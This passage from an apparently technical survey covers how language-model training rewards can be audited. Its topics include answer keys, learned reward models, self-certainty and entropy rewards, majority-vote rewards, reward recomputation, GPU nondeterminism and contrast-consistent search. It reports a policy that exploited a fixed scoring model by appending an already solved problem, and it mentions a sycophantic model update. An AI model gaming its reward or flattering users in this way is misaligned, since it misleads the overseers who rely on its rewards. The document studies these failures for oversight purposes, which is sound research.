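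When a narrow test is used in training, it can reinforce a lucky guess. If only one rollout in a group happens to use the expected function name, that rollout gets a large advantage. The engineers could identify such cases because they had the test files and could compare them with the problem report, a standard outside any model. The audit therefore depended on the reward being disputable. People may be slow to dispute a reward even when they can, since three experts had already approved every one of these tasks. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026.

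### Opening a learned reward model

Test files are easy to read, but a learned reward model is a network with billions of weights. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents software for examining one from the inside. It uses the fact that a typical reward model ends with a simple calculation. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, $h_{\text{final}}$, plus a constant:

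$$r = w_r^\top h_{\text{final}} + b_r.$$

Each layer of the network adds two contributions to this hidden state. One comes from its attention component, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the other from its feed-forward component, which processes each position separately. The score is therefore an exact sum of parts. A 32-layer model has 65 parts plus the constant, with two from each layer and one from the initial representation of the text. An auditor can list which parts raised an answer's score and which lowered it.

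However, the score may not depend on a component that contributes a lot to it, because later layers may compensate if that component changes. The software tests this by patching, which means copying one component's activations from one answer into the network's processing of another answer to the same prompt, then measuring how much the score changes. Nadaf compared the two methods on two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. If both methods ranked the components in the same order, the rank correlation would be +1. It averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects when patched.

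This limits what an auditor can conclude from the contributions alone, but an auditor who holds the reward model's weights can still intervene on the model and observe the effect. The software can also compare scores for pairs of answers that differ in length, formatting or sycophancy, although Nadaf recommends that users supply their own pairs because the built-in set is small. All these tests depend on recomputability, since they run a saved reward model repeatedly. An auditor could use them to look for a preference for flattery before training starts.

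### Late discoveries, mostly in-house

Apart from Nadaf's work, developers ran most of these audits on their own systems, and several of the errors had lasted a long time. The grading mistakes at OpenAI and Anthropic each persisted across several models because they left no obvious sign in behaviour, and they continued until someone checked what the graders had received. OpenAI noticed the sycophantic update within days, but that fault was visible in ordinary conversations.

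Outside reviewers also depended on what the developer chose to show them. Redwood Research at first struggled to assess key claims in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood found the revised post reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI where it gives no evidence, but "absolutely not convincing" for readers who assume that OpenAI would report selectively. OpenAI still held the material needed for a stronger check, including the graders and their inputs.

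## Rewards made from the model's confidence or agreement

The audits at OpenAI and Anthropic began with material outside the model being trained, such as a grader's input or a test file. When the reward is made from the model's own confidence or agreement, auditors have much less of this material to inspect.

He et al. (March 2026) sort training methods that need no human labels by the source of the reward. Some of these rewards are external, meaning their source doesn't depend on the model. For example, a developer can hide the next passage of an existing document and reward the model for predicting it, or reward a proposed integral when a numerical check at a few points agrees with it. The rest are confidence and agreement rewards, which come from the model's own outputs, and rewards read from activations belong to neither group.

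### Scoring confidence

Self-certainty, the score that Zhao and colleagues used, measures how far the model is from treating every possible next token as equally likely. Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_{t,j}$ the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. For a rollout of $T$ tokens,

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log(V p_{t,j}).$$

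$U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token a probability of $1/V$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is zero when the model's probabilities are uniform and grows as they concentrate. The formula averages it over the whole rollout.

For example, suppose a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Multiplying each by 4 gives 3.88 and three values of 0.04, with natural logarithms of about 1.36 and −3.22. The four logarithms average −2.08, and the score is the negative of that average, 2.08. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 score only about 0.05.

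Another confidence reward is the negative of the average entropy:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy reward gives the two distributions above −0.17 and −1.33, so it ranks them in the same order as self-certainty. But self-certainty gives the logarithm of every token's probability equal weight, so a model can raise it by making unlikely tokens even less likely. If the first distribution changes to 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the top token is no more probable than before. The entropy reward rises only from −0.17 to −0.14, while self-certainty nearly doubles, from 2.08 to 4.10. A developer who discloses only that training "rewarded confidence" hasn't said which of these two rewards the model was trained to increase.

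The probability of the whole rollout is a third option. It uses only the tokens the model actually wrote:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Every extra token lowers the product, so this reward favours short answers. Dividing the logarithm by the length can reverse that preference. For example, if each token has a probability of 0.9 in a 100-token answer and 0.94 in a 200-token answer, the log-probabilities sum to −10.5 and −12.4, and the short answer gets the higher reward. The averages per token are −0.105 and −0.062, so dividing by length gives the long answer the higher reward.

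*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines its entropy and log-probability rewards as sums over the rollout. He and colleagues list the same rewards as averages in their summary table. Someone who rebuilt the method from that table would be training on a different objective.

### Scoring agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward the model for agreeing with itself. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each rollout, finds the most common answer $a^*$, and sets

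$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = a^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training then proceeds exactly as it would with an answer key, except that the most common answer has replaced the key.

Suppose a model is asked how many handshakes take place when three couples meet and each person shakes hands once with everyone except their own partner. Six people form 15 pairs, and three of those pairs are couples, so the correct answer is 12. Suppose also that in five of eight attempts the model counts every pair and answers 15, and in the other three it leaves out the couples and answers 12.

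| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Answer-key reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 12 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |

The average reward is 0.625 under the vote and 0.375 under the key, and the standard deviation is about 0.48 under both. The advantages are exact opposites, so training on the vote makes the mistake more common by as much as training on the key would make it rarer. If the five had been right and the three wrong, the two rewards would have been identical. Majority voting gives the same training signal as a correct answer key on any question where the majority is right, which is the best reason to expect it to work.

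The vote also depends on which eight rollouts the model happens to produce. If the model has a five in eight chance of answering 15 and otherwise answers 12, a new set of eight rollouts would give 12 the majority about 14% of the time and produce a tie about 21% of the time. The same answer to the same question could then receive a different reward, even though the model hasn't changed. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this dependence on a finite sample as central to whether such votes are reliable.

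Counting votes requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is harder for answers in ordinary prose. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, group answers by meaning, putting two in the same cluster if each implies the other. With $G$ rollouts, the reward is the share that fall in the same cluster as rollout $i$:

$$r_i = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}.$$

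In the handshake example, 15 earns 0.625 and 12 earns 0.375. GRPO rescales these to the same advantages as the majority vote, +0.77 and −1.29. The two methods give different advantages when there are more than two answers. If five rollouts end in 15, two in 12 and one in 9, the majority vote gives both minority answers −1.29. The cluster reward gives 12 about −1.07 and 9 about −1.68, so it penalizes the rarest answer most, whether or not that answer is right.

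For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues form the clusters with text-matching rules. For free-form answers they use a small language model, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) identifies as DeBERTa-v3-large. This model is external to the policy, but they use it only to check whether two answers mean the same thing, so it doesn't provide an independent standard of correctness. Its mistakes can still change a reward. Zhang and colleagues also skip questions on which the answers are too scattered or already too uniform, so an auditor would need the two cut-off values as well as the formula.

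### What the first experiments found

The original experiments were run in 2025 on small open models, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful.

Zhao and colleagues published their method, Intuitor, at the ICLR conference in 2026. Besides the 3-billion-parameter model, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose accuracy on MATH problems rose from 63.6% to 75.0% whether the reward came from self-certainty or the answer key. When they trained the smaller model with its most common answer in place of the key, it reached 63.6%, the same as with the real key.

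Training with self-certainty sometimes produced better results than training with the key on tasks outside the training data. After training on mathematics alone, the 3-billion-parameter model improved from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with self-certainty, but fell to 8.5% with the key. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, scored 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with the key, and OLMo-2, a model with public training data, scored 2.8% with either.

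Training for one pass through the data with self-certainty as the reward, then one pass with the answer key, gave 67.2% on MATH problems, compared with 64.4% for two passes with the answer key. Averaging the two advantages within a single run did not give this benefit.

Zhao and colleagues used the current policy, as it changed during training, to calculate the self-certainty of its own rollouts. They also tried using a fixed copy of the starting model. By about step 100, the policy had learned to raise the score from the fixed copy by appending an already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy fell. The fixed copy would have been much easier to audit, but in this experiment it was also easier to exploit.

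Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions without their answers. For each question, the model generated 64 rollouts for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Practising on the test questions gives a model an advantage, so these scores aren't comparable to ordinary test results. But models trained on one test also improved on the others, which memorised answers would not explain.

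One of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that training only teaches a model to repeat its majority answers. On problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. Some of the majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training.

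Zuo and colleagues also explain how most rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is usually wrong. At the start of the AIME run, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of questions, but reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what a correct answer key would have given, was 92%. The model's wrong answers varied, so when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong rollouts disagreed with it and correctly received a reward of 0.

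However, reward accuracy can be high even when the update favors a wrong answer. Suppose all eight attempts at the handshake question are wrong: two give 15, and the other six each give a different answer. Six of the eight rewards are correct, so reward accuracy is 75%. But only the two attempts that give 15 have a positive advantage, at +1.73 each. An answer key would give all eight the same reward and leave the policy unchanged.

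Agarwal and colleagues tested entropy rewards on a wider range of tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics questions with four rollouts per question. Rewarding low token entropy raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%. When they rewarded answers that matched an answer key instead, the average reached 43.9% with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others, and 42.1% with GRPO.

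The same reward raised the MATH-500 score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 0.4 points, while answer-key training raised it by 11.4. It also barely changed Qwen2.5's accuracy at predicting individual people's value judgements, which went from 65.9% to 66.0%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model whose confidence already tracks correctness on the task.

| Reward | Model | Test | Before | Internal-state reward | Answer key |
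|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Self-certainty (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 43.6% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| Most common answer (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Token entropy (Agarwal and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics tests | 24.9% | 42.9% | 43.9% |
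| Token entropy (Agarwal and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 40.6% | 41.0% | 52.0% |

Agarwal and colleagues also used a validation set to decide when to stop each run. If that set had answers, as validation sets usually do, external labels influenced the finished model even though they weren't part of the reward. The stopping point matters a good deal for these methods because long runs can lose their early gains.

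Part of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning, since a model can fail a mathematics test by putting its answer in the wrong format. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared an entropy reward with a reward for correct formatting alone. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 11.0% to 15.6% with the format reward and to 27.0% with the entropy reward, so formatting can't explain the whole gain. For a Llama model on the same test, the format reward did slightly better than the entropy reward.

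They also tested random rewards. The Qwen model averaged 50.2% across five tests before training, 52.8% after training with rewards decided by coin toss, and 57.7% after training with the entropy reward. About a third of the entropy reward's improvement therefore appeared even when the reward carried no information. Majority voting and self-certainty reached 55.9% and 55.5%. All these runs except the one on grade-school problems used the same questions for training and testing.

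Most of the favourable results involve Qwen models, so these models may already have seen the test questions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses this with a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained from scratch on data screened to remove test questions. It reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding after about ten updates on a single unlabelled question. Ten updates can't have taught the model much mathematics, so the reward probably brought out abilities it already had.

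### Written judgements and code execution

A model can also be told to judge its own answer by writing an assessment and giving a score, which leaves more evidence to audit. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models this way, while He and colleagues exclude such general "self-rewarding" methods from their analysis. The standard still comes from the model, so it isn't independent. But suppose the assessment gives an answer to the handshake problem full marks because six people form 15 pairs. A reader can object that partners don't shake hands. The written reasons may not be what produced the score, but they give an auditor a claim to check, which an entropy reward of −0.17 does not.

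A model can also check its answers by writing and running a program. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to correct votes where a popular wrong answer would otherwise gain a larger share with each round of training. A short program that lists the permitted handshakes prints 12 no matter how many rollouts end in 15. This check is external because the result of running a given program doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

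The model still chooses which program to run, though. If it forgets to exclude couples, the program will run without errors but count them too, and print 15. If the developer saved the code, an auditor can find the missing condition, run a corrected version, and use the result to recompute and dispute the reward.

### Use in frontier training

Most public evidence about large developers concerns external rewards. He et al. name DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series as leading models whose developers scaled up training against known answers.

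Among the examples given by He and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to a self-assessed reward, since its training used the results of self-verification. They class this reward as external and list it beside systems that check formal proofs by computer. But a proof checker applies fixed rules that anyone can run, while a model's verdict on a proof depends on the model that gave it. How far an outsider could audit such a reward therefore depends on whether the developer kept that model and its written verdicts.

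Most research on confidence and agreement rewards has come from universities, including Berkeley, Tsinghua, Illinois and Carnegie Mellon, though two of the researchers behind the cluster reward worked at Tencent's AI laboratory. The largest model in the original experiments described here had 32 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues left tests on models with hundreds of billions of parameters to future work.

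This evidence doesn't establish whether any frontier developer has trained a released model on its own confidence or agreement. Even if a report describes an answer key, the developer may also have included a small confidence term in the same reward, or used majority votes in place of missing answers at an earlier stage. Publishing the finished weights wouldn't show which rewards were used, because answer-key rewards and confidence or agreement rewards can produce models with nearly the same scores. Outsiders would need the developer to state which rewards it used at each stage, and they would need some way to check that statement.

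## Recomputing the reward after training

Suppose a developer's log records the reward a rollout received at step 400, and someone outside the company wants to check it. They can check some kinds of reward with two short pieces of text, but others require a copy of the model exactly as it was at step 400.

### What each reward requires

To check a score from an answer key, the second party needs the rollout's final answer, the matching entry in the key, and the program that compares them. The check works even if the developer has deleted the model and every other rollout.

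Recomputing a majority-vote reward requires more text but no model weights. The second party needs the final answer of every rollout that voted and the rule for breaking ties. Zuo et al. trained on only half of the rollouts that voted, so a log of the training rollouts wouldn't be enough to repeat their count. He et al. list agreement rewards that require still more. Co-Reward adds a second vote on a paraphrased version of the question, so a check also needs the answers to the paraphrase. RLCCF combines votes from several models and gives more weight to models whose own answers agree more often, so a check needs answers from all of them.

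Self-certainty doesn't depend on the other rollouts, but it can't be checked from the final answer because the score averages over every token in the vocabulary at every position of the rollout. The second party needs either the exact checkpoint that scored the rollout or the full probability distribution at each position. Saved distributions allow only a weaker check, because the second party can repeat the averaging but has to trust that the distributions came from the model. With the checkpoint, they can compute the distributions themselves, but proving that the run used that checkpoint is a separate problem.

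The developer also has to save the rollout as a sequence of token numbers. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that converting text back into tokens can give a different sequence from the one the model wrote. They also warn that software may report different probabilities from those it used to draw the tokens. For example, a common setting called top-p discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Self-certainty needs the distribution from before this step, because a discarded token has a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is infinite.

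| Reward | Text needed | Also needed | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | One final answer | The key and the comparison program | None |
| Majority vote | Every final answer in the vote | The comparison program and the tie rule | None |
| Self-certainty | The prompt and every token of the rollout | Sampling and scoring settings | The checkpoint that scored it, or full distributions |

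Some confidence rewards need much less data. The log-probability reward uses one number per token, and a reward that He and colleagues call probability disparity uses only the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position of the final answer. A developer could log these numbers with little storage, but an outsider without the weights would still have to trust that they are accurate.

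### The same answer with a different score

Even a reproducible score can change from one training step to the next. In the handshake example, an answer of 12 scores 0 when five of the eight rollouts end in 15. If five of the eight end in 12 at a later step, the same answer scores 1. Both scores are correct under the voting rule, but scoring against an answer key would have given 1 each time.

He et al. tested how often the majority answer changes during training. They trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts at each step, and the majority answer never changed in 50 steps. But ordinary runs use far fewer rollouts, and at the start the leading answers had only 7% to 15% of the probability. In a group of eight rollouts, an answer with a 7% share would be missing more than half the time, and one with 15% about a quarter of the time, and some other answer would then win the vote.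 By step 50 the leading answers had more than 98%, so even eight rollouts would almost always have produced the same winner. The majority answer is therefore least stable early in training, at least on problems where the model begins with many competing answers.

Self-certainty can change at every update, even for the same text. Zhao and colleagues found that average self-certainty on MATH problems was higher after training, including in models they had trained with an answer key. If self-certainty rises by the same amount for every rollout in a group, the change cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. If it rises more for some rollouts than others, their ranking can change, and so can the answer that training favours.

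The step number may not be precise enough to identify the right weights. When a developer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, the later updates use rewards from an earlier policy. He et al. varied the number of updates per batch of 64 questions in majority-vote training. Training was most stable with one update per batch, and it collapsed within 20 steps with 64. They attribute this collapse to outdated rewards, but 20 steps of 64 updates make 1,280 updates, and even their most stable run collapsed after about 1,000. The total number of updates could therefore explain much of the difference.

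A fixed copy of a model would give stable scores, and a single checkpoint would be enough to recompute them all. But Zhao and colleagues found that their policy learned to exploit such a copy, and they suggest updating the scoring model periodically in larger runs. Their experiment doesn't show whether periodic updates would prevent the exploitation. If a developer replaced the scoring model every 50 steps, recomputing the scores from a 1,000-step run would require 20 checkpoints, and scores within each 50-step block would be comparable.

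### What the records would cost

The storage needed for a self-certainty run is a matter of arithmetic. For a model with 1.7 billion weights at two bytes each:

- One checkpoint: 1.7 billion × 2 bytes = 3.4 GB.
- A checkpoint for each of 1,000 steps: 3.4 TB.

For full distributions over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, also at two bytes per number:

- One position in a rollout: 150,000 × 2 bytes = 300 kB.
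- One step with 32 prompts, 8 rollouts per prompt and 7,000 tokens per rollout: about 1.8 million positions, or 540 GB.
- 1,000 steps: 540 TB.

Checkpoints take about 160 times less storage than the distributions here, and they allow the stronger check. With He and colleagues' default settings of 64 prompts and up to 7,168 tokens per rollout, the distributions would take up 1.1 TB per step if every rollout reached the limit.

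The comparison changes with model size because a checkpoint grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the size of the distributions depends only on the vocabulary and the amount of text.

| Model size | One checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints | Distributions for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 3.4 GB | 3.4 TB | 540 TB |
| 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 140 TB | 540 TB |
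| 1 trillion weights | 2 TB | 2,000 TB | 540 TB |

The two options require equal resources for a model with about 270 billion weights. For larger models, the distributions require less, unless the developer also generates more or longer rollouts.

The records for the other rewards are much smaller. At 20 bytes per answer, the 256 final answers from each step would take about 5 MB over the whole run, which is enough to repeat every majority vote. Saving all the rollouts as token IDs, at four bytes each, would take about 7 GB.

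Saving only the most likely tokens would shrink the distributions. The sampling software in Li and colleagues' experiments returns the top 128. At six bytes for each token and its probability, this would reduce 540 GB per step to about 1.4 GB. It would work well for an entropy reward if those 128 tokens held nearly all the probability. It wouldn't work for self-certainty, which weights all 150,000 tokens equally, because the list would omit 99.9% of the terms in the average.

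A developer could also save every fiftieth checkpoint, which would take only 68 GB for the 1.7-billion-weight model. To check the steps in between, an auditor would have to recreate the missing checkpoints by repeating the updates. That works only if the computer produces exactly the same numbers the second time, and often it doesn't.

### Why the same weights give different numbers

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round them after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this matters for language models because graphics processors (GPUs) compute these sums in parallel.

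The order of the additions doesn't have to be random. Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab found that the same operation on inputs of the same shape can give identical results every time, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes. But a GPU usually processes several texts together in a batch, and the software may divide the sums differently when the batch size changes. A rollout's probabilities can therefore depend on how many other rollouts were processed with it, and a log of the rollout alone wouldn't include that number.

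In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in four open models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They repeated each run 50 times and tracked the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 1% of the probabilities varied by as much as 5 percentage points. About 90% varied by less than 0.01 points, but most of those were close to zero, where probabilities hardly vary. The variation was much larger for probabilities between 20% and 80%, and it increased with batch size. It was similar on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei processor. Every run used a single processor, so differences may be larger when a model is spread across several.

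Small differences have much larger effects if an auditor has the model regenerate its answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises measurements from 2025 in which models always chose the most likely token, with no deliberate randomness. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, accuracy on the 2024 AIME still varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' answers to nearly every problem diverged within about the first 100 tokens. An auditor should therefore rescore the saved rollouts rather than generate new ones.

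Training adds another source of differences. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and calculate updates with another, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Both programs load the same weights but calculate differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that two such programs gave to the same tokens while training Qwen3-1.7B. The average difference was small, but for a few tokens it was close to 1, meaning one program gave the token nearly three times the probability the other did. In an example from a larger model, the sampling software wrote "The problem states that", while the training software gave a colon a higher probability than "that" after "states".

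The same work shows that these differences can change the course of training. It introduces VeXact, sampling software that matches the training software bit for bit, and compares it with the widely used vLLM on a 30-billion-weight model. The training reward reached 0.753 with VeXact, while with vLLM it rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. An auditor who repeated fifty updates with slightly different software could therefore end up with a model noticeably different from the one that scored the rollouts.

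Li and colleagues separate such numerical differences from those due to outdated weights. An auditor can use the same separation to trace a mismatch. Let $q_k$ be the recorded probability of a token at step $k$, and let $p_k$ and $p_m$ be the probabilities that the auditor's software gives with the weights from steps $k$ and $m$. Then

$$\log p_m - \log q_k = \underbrace{(\log p_m - \log p_k)}_{\text{different weights}} + \underbrace{(\log p_k - \log q_k)}_{\text{different software}}.$$

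In the experiments, the error from low precision stayed roughly constant during training, while the error from outdated weights grew as the weights changed. The effects of the two on training were also compared, using a small model and an arithmetic puzzle. Normal training reached 46.5% accuracy. Without any correction, training on rollouts from a low-precision copy of the current weights reached 26.4%, and training on rollouts from the original weights reached 0.2%. These figures measure training results, not errors in recorded scores, but they suggest that using the wrong checkpoint is a more serious problem than running the right one at lower precision.

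### When a small difference changes the ranking

Numerical differences don't affect a recomputed answer-key score or majority vote, because the second party works from saved answers. They do affect confidence rewards, and self-certainty is more exposed than Fu and colleagues' results might suggest. A model calculates its probabilities from a raw score, or logit, for each token. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the self-certainty at one position is

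$$\log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j z_j - \log V.$$

Suppose the top token has a probability of 99% and rounding raises its logit by 0.01. Its probability increases by only about 0.0001, but self-certainty increases by about 0.01. Fu and colleagues found that logits vary by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, so even positions where the probability hardly changes can add error to this reward.

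Averaging over a long rollout removes much of the error. If the errors at different positions are independent, averaging over 7,000 tokens makes the typical error about 84 times smaller. An error that affects every rollout in the group equally cancels out in GRPO. The remaining error can reverse the order of two rollouts only if their scores are extremely close. If the rest of the group is widely spread, such a reversal hardly matters, because the two rollouts have almost the same advantage.

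The error matters most when all the scores in a group are close together, because GRPO then magnifies it along with the real differences. If the independent error is a tenth as large as the spread of the original scores, the original and recomputed scores have a correlation of about 0.995. If the error is as large as the spread, the correlation falls to about 0.71, and many rollouts could change rank. An error that large relative to the spread is most likely when the rollouts are nearly identical. Fu and colleagues measured token probabilities, not how whole rollouts ranked, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

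### Making the calculation repeatable

Higher precision reduces the differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that using 32-bit arithmetic in parts of the calculation can help but doesn't guarantee identical results. Storing the whole model in 32 bits would double the memory it needs.

A more reliable fix is to keep the order of operations the same for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released GPU programs that do this in 2025. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, these programs make matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and their results can still differ between types of GPU. The paper also presents ReproFuse, which gives identical results across GPU types by using only operations that follow a common arithmetic standard. An auditor could then check a run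 on a different type of GPU from the developer's. DeepSeek has developed faster ways to keep the order fixed for its V4 model, so the approach isn't limited to small experiments.

Other methods compensate for the differences during training, for example by limiting the influence of tokens on which the two programs disagree. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that a careful combination of these methods can produce results close to those of software that matches exactly. These methods can make training more stable, but they don't help anyone reproduce a recorded score.

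If exact repetition isn't possible, the developer can record the software version, processor type, number format, batch arrangement and the program that calculated the reward. An auditor can then rescore a rollout several times to find the normal range of variation. A logged score well outside that range would need an explanation, such as a wrong checkpoint or an altered log. But if the range is as wide as the spread of scores in the group, the auditor can't tell which rollouts deserved the higher rewards, even from an accurate log.

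## Why a consistency objective does not say what is learned

As with "reward certainty", an overseer can fully understand the rule "reward answers that agree with each other" without knowing which answers it favours. The argument against relying on such a rule has three premises:

1. Many different sets of answers satisfy a consistency rule equally well.
2. Which set training reinforces depends on the model's starting weights and on chance.
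3. Nobody can read those weights as a statement of a standard.

If all three are true, reading the objective doesn't tell an overseer what training rewarded.

Many different sets of answers can earn the full agreement reward. A policy that always answers 15 to the handshake question earns it on every rollout, and so does a policy that always answers 12. If each of 100 questions has ten possible answers, there are $10^{100}$ ways to agree perfectly, and only one matches the answer key. It is less obvious whether training is likely to produce a set other than the correct one in practice. Researchers have studied this closely for a method that extracts yes/no answers from a model's activations.

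### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, without changing the model's weights. Like a reward based on confidence and agreement, the probe's objective uses no correct answers, though it isn't a reinforcement learning reward.

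The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". The model processes both, and the method records the hidden state at the last token of each. It then subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe doesn't simply learn to recognise the last word. The probe takes a weighted sum of the remaining numbers and converts it into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

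$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. To answer a question, the method averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and compares the result with 0.5.

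The losses don't determine which side of 0.5 means "yes". Burns and colleagues scored the answers both ways and reported the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to settle this without labels. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probes' accuracy didn't fall.

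### A false rule with a perfect score

Burns and colleagues argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any other yes/no rule can do as well as truth on the two losses.

The first theorem in "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" starts with an arbitrary rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. If a probe outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, its consistency loss is $[h - h]^2 = 0$. Its confidence loss is also zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero, and no probe can have a lower total loss.

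For example, let $h$ be 1 whenever the question contains a digit:

| Question | Truth: $p(x^+),\ p(x^-)$ | Digit rule: $p(x^+),\ p(x^-)$ | Loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 17 × 24 equal to 408? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 equal to 237? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The digit rule gets two of the four questions right, no better than tossing a coin, but its loss is as low as that of the correct answers. All 16 possible sets of answers to these questions have the same loss.

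Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers probes with outputs in between. For any probe $p$ and any yes/no rule $g$, we can build an altered probe by subtracting both of $p$'s probabilities from 1 wherever its answer differs from $g$'s. The altered probe gives the same answers as $g$ and has the same loss as $p$.

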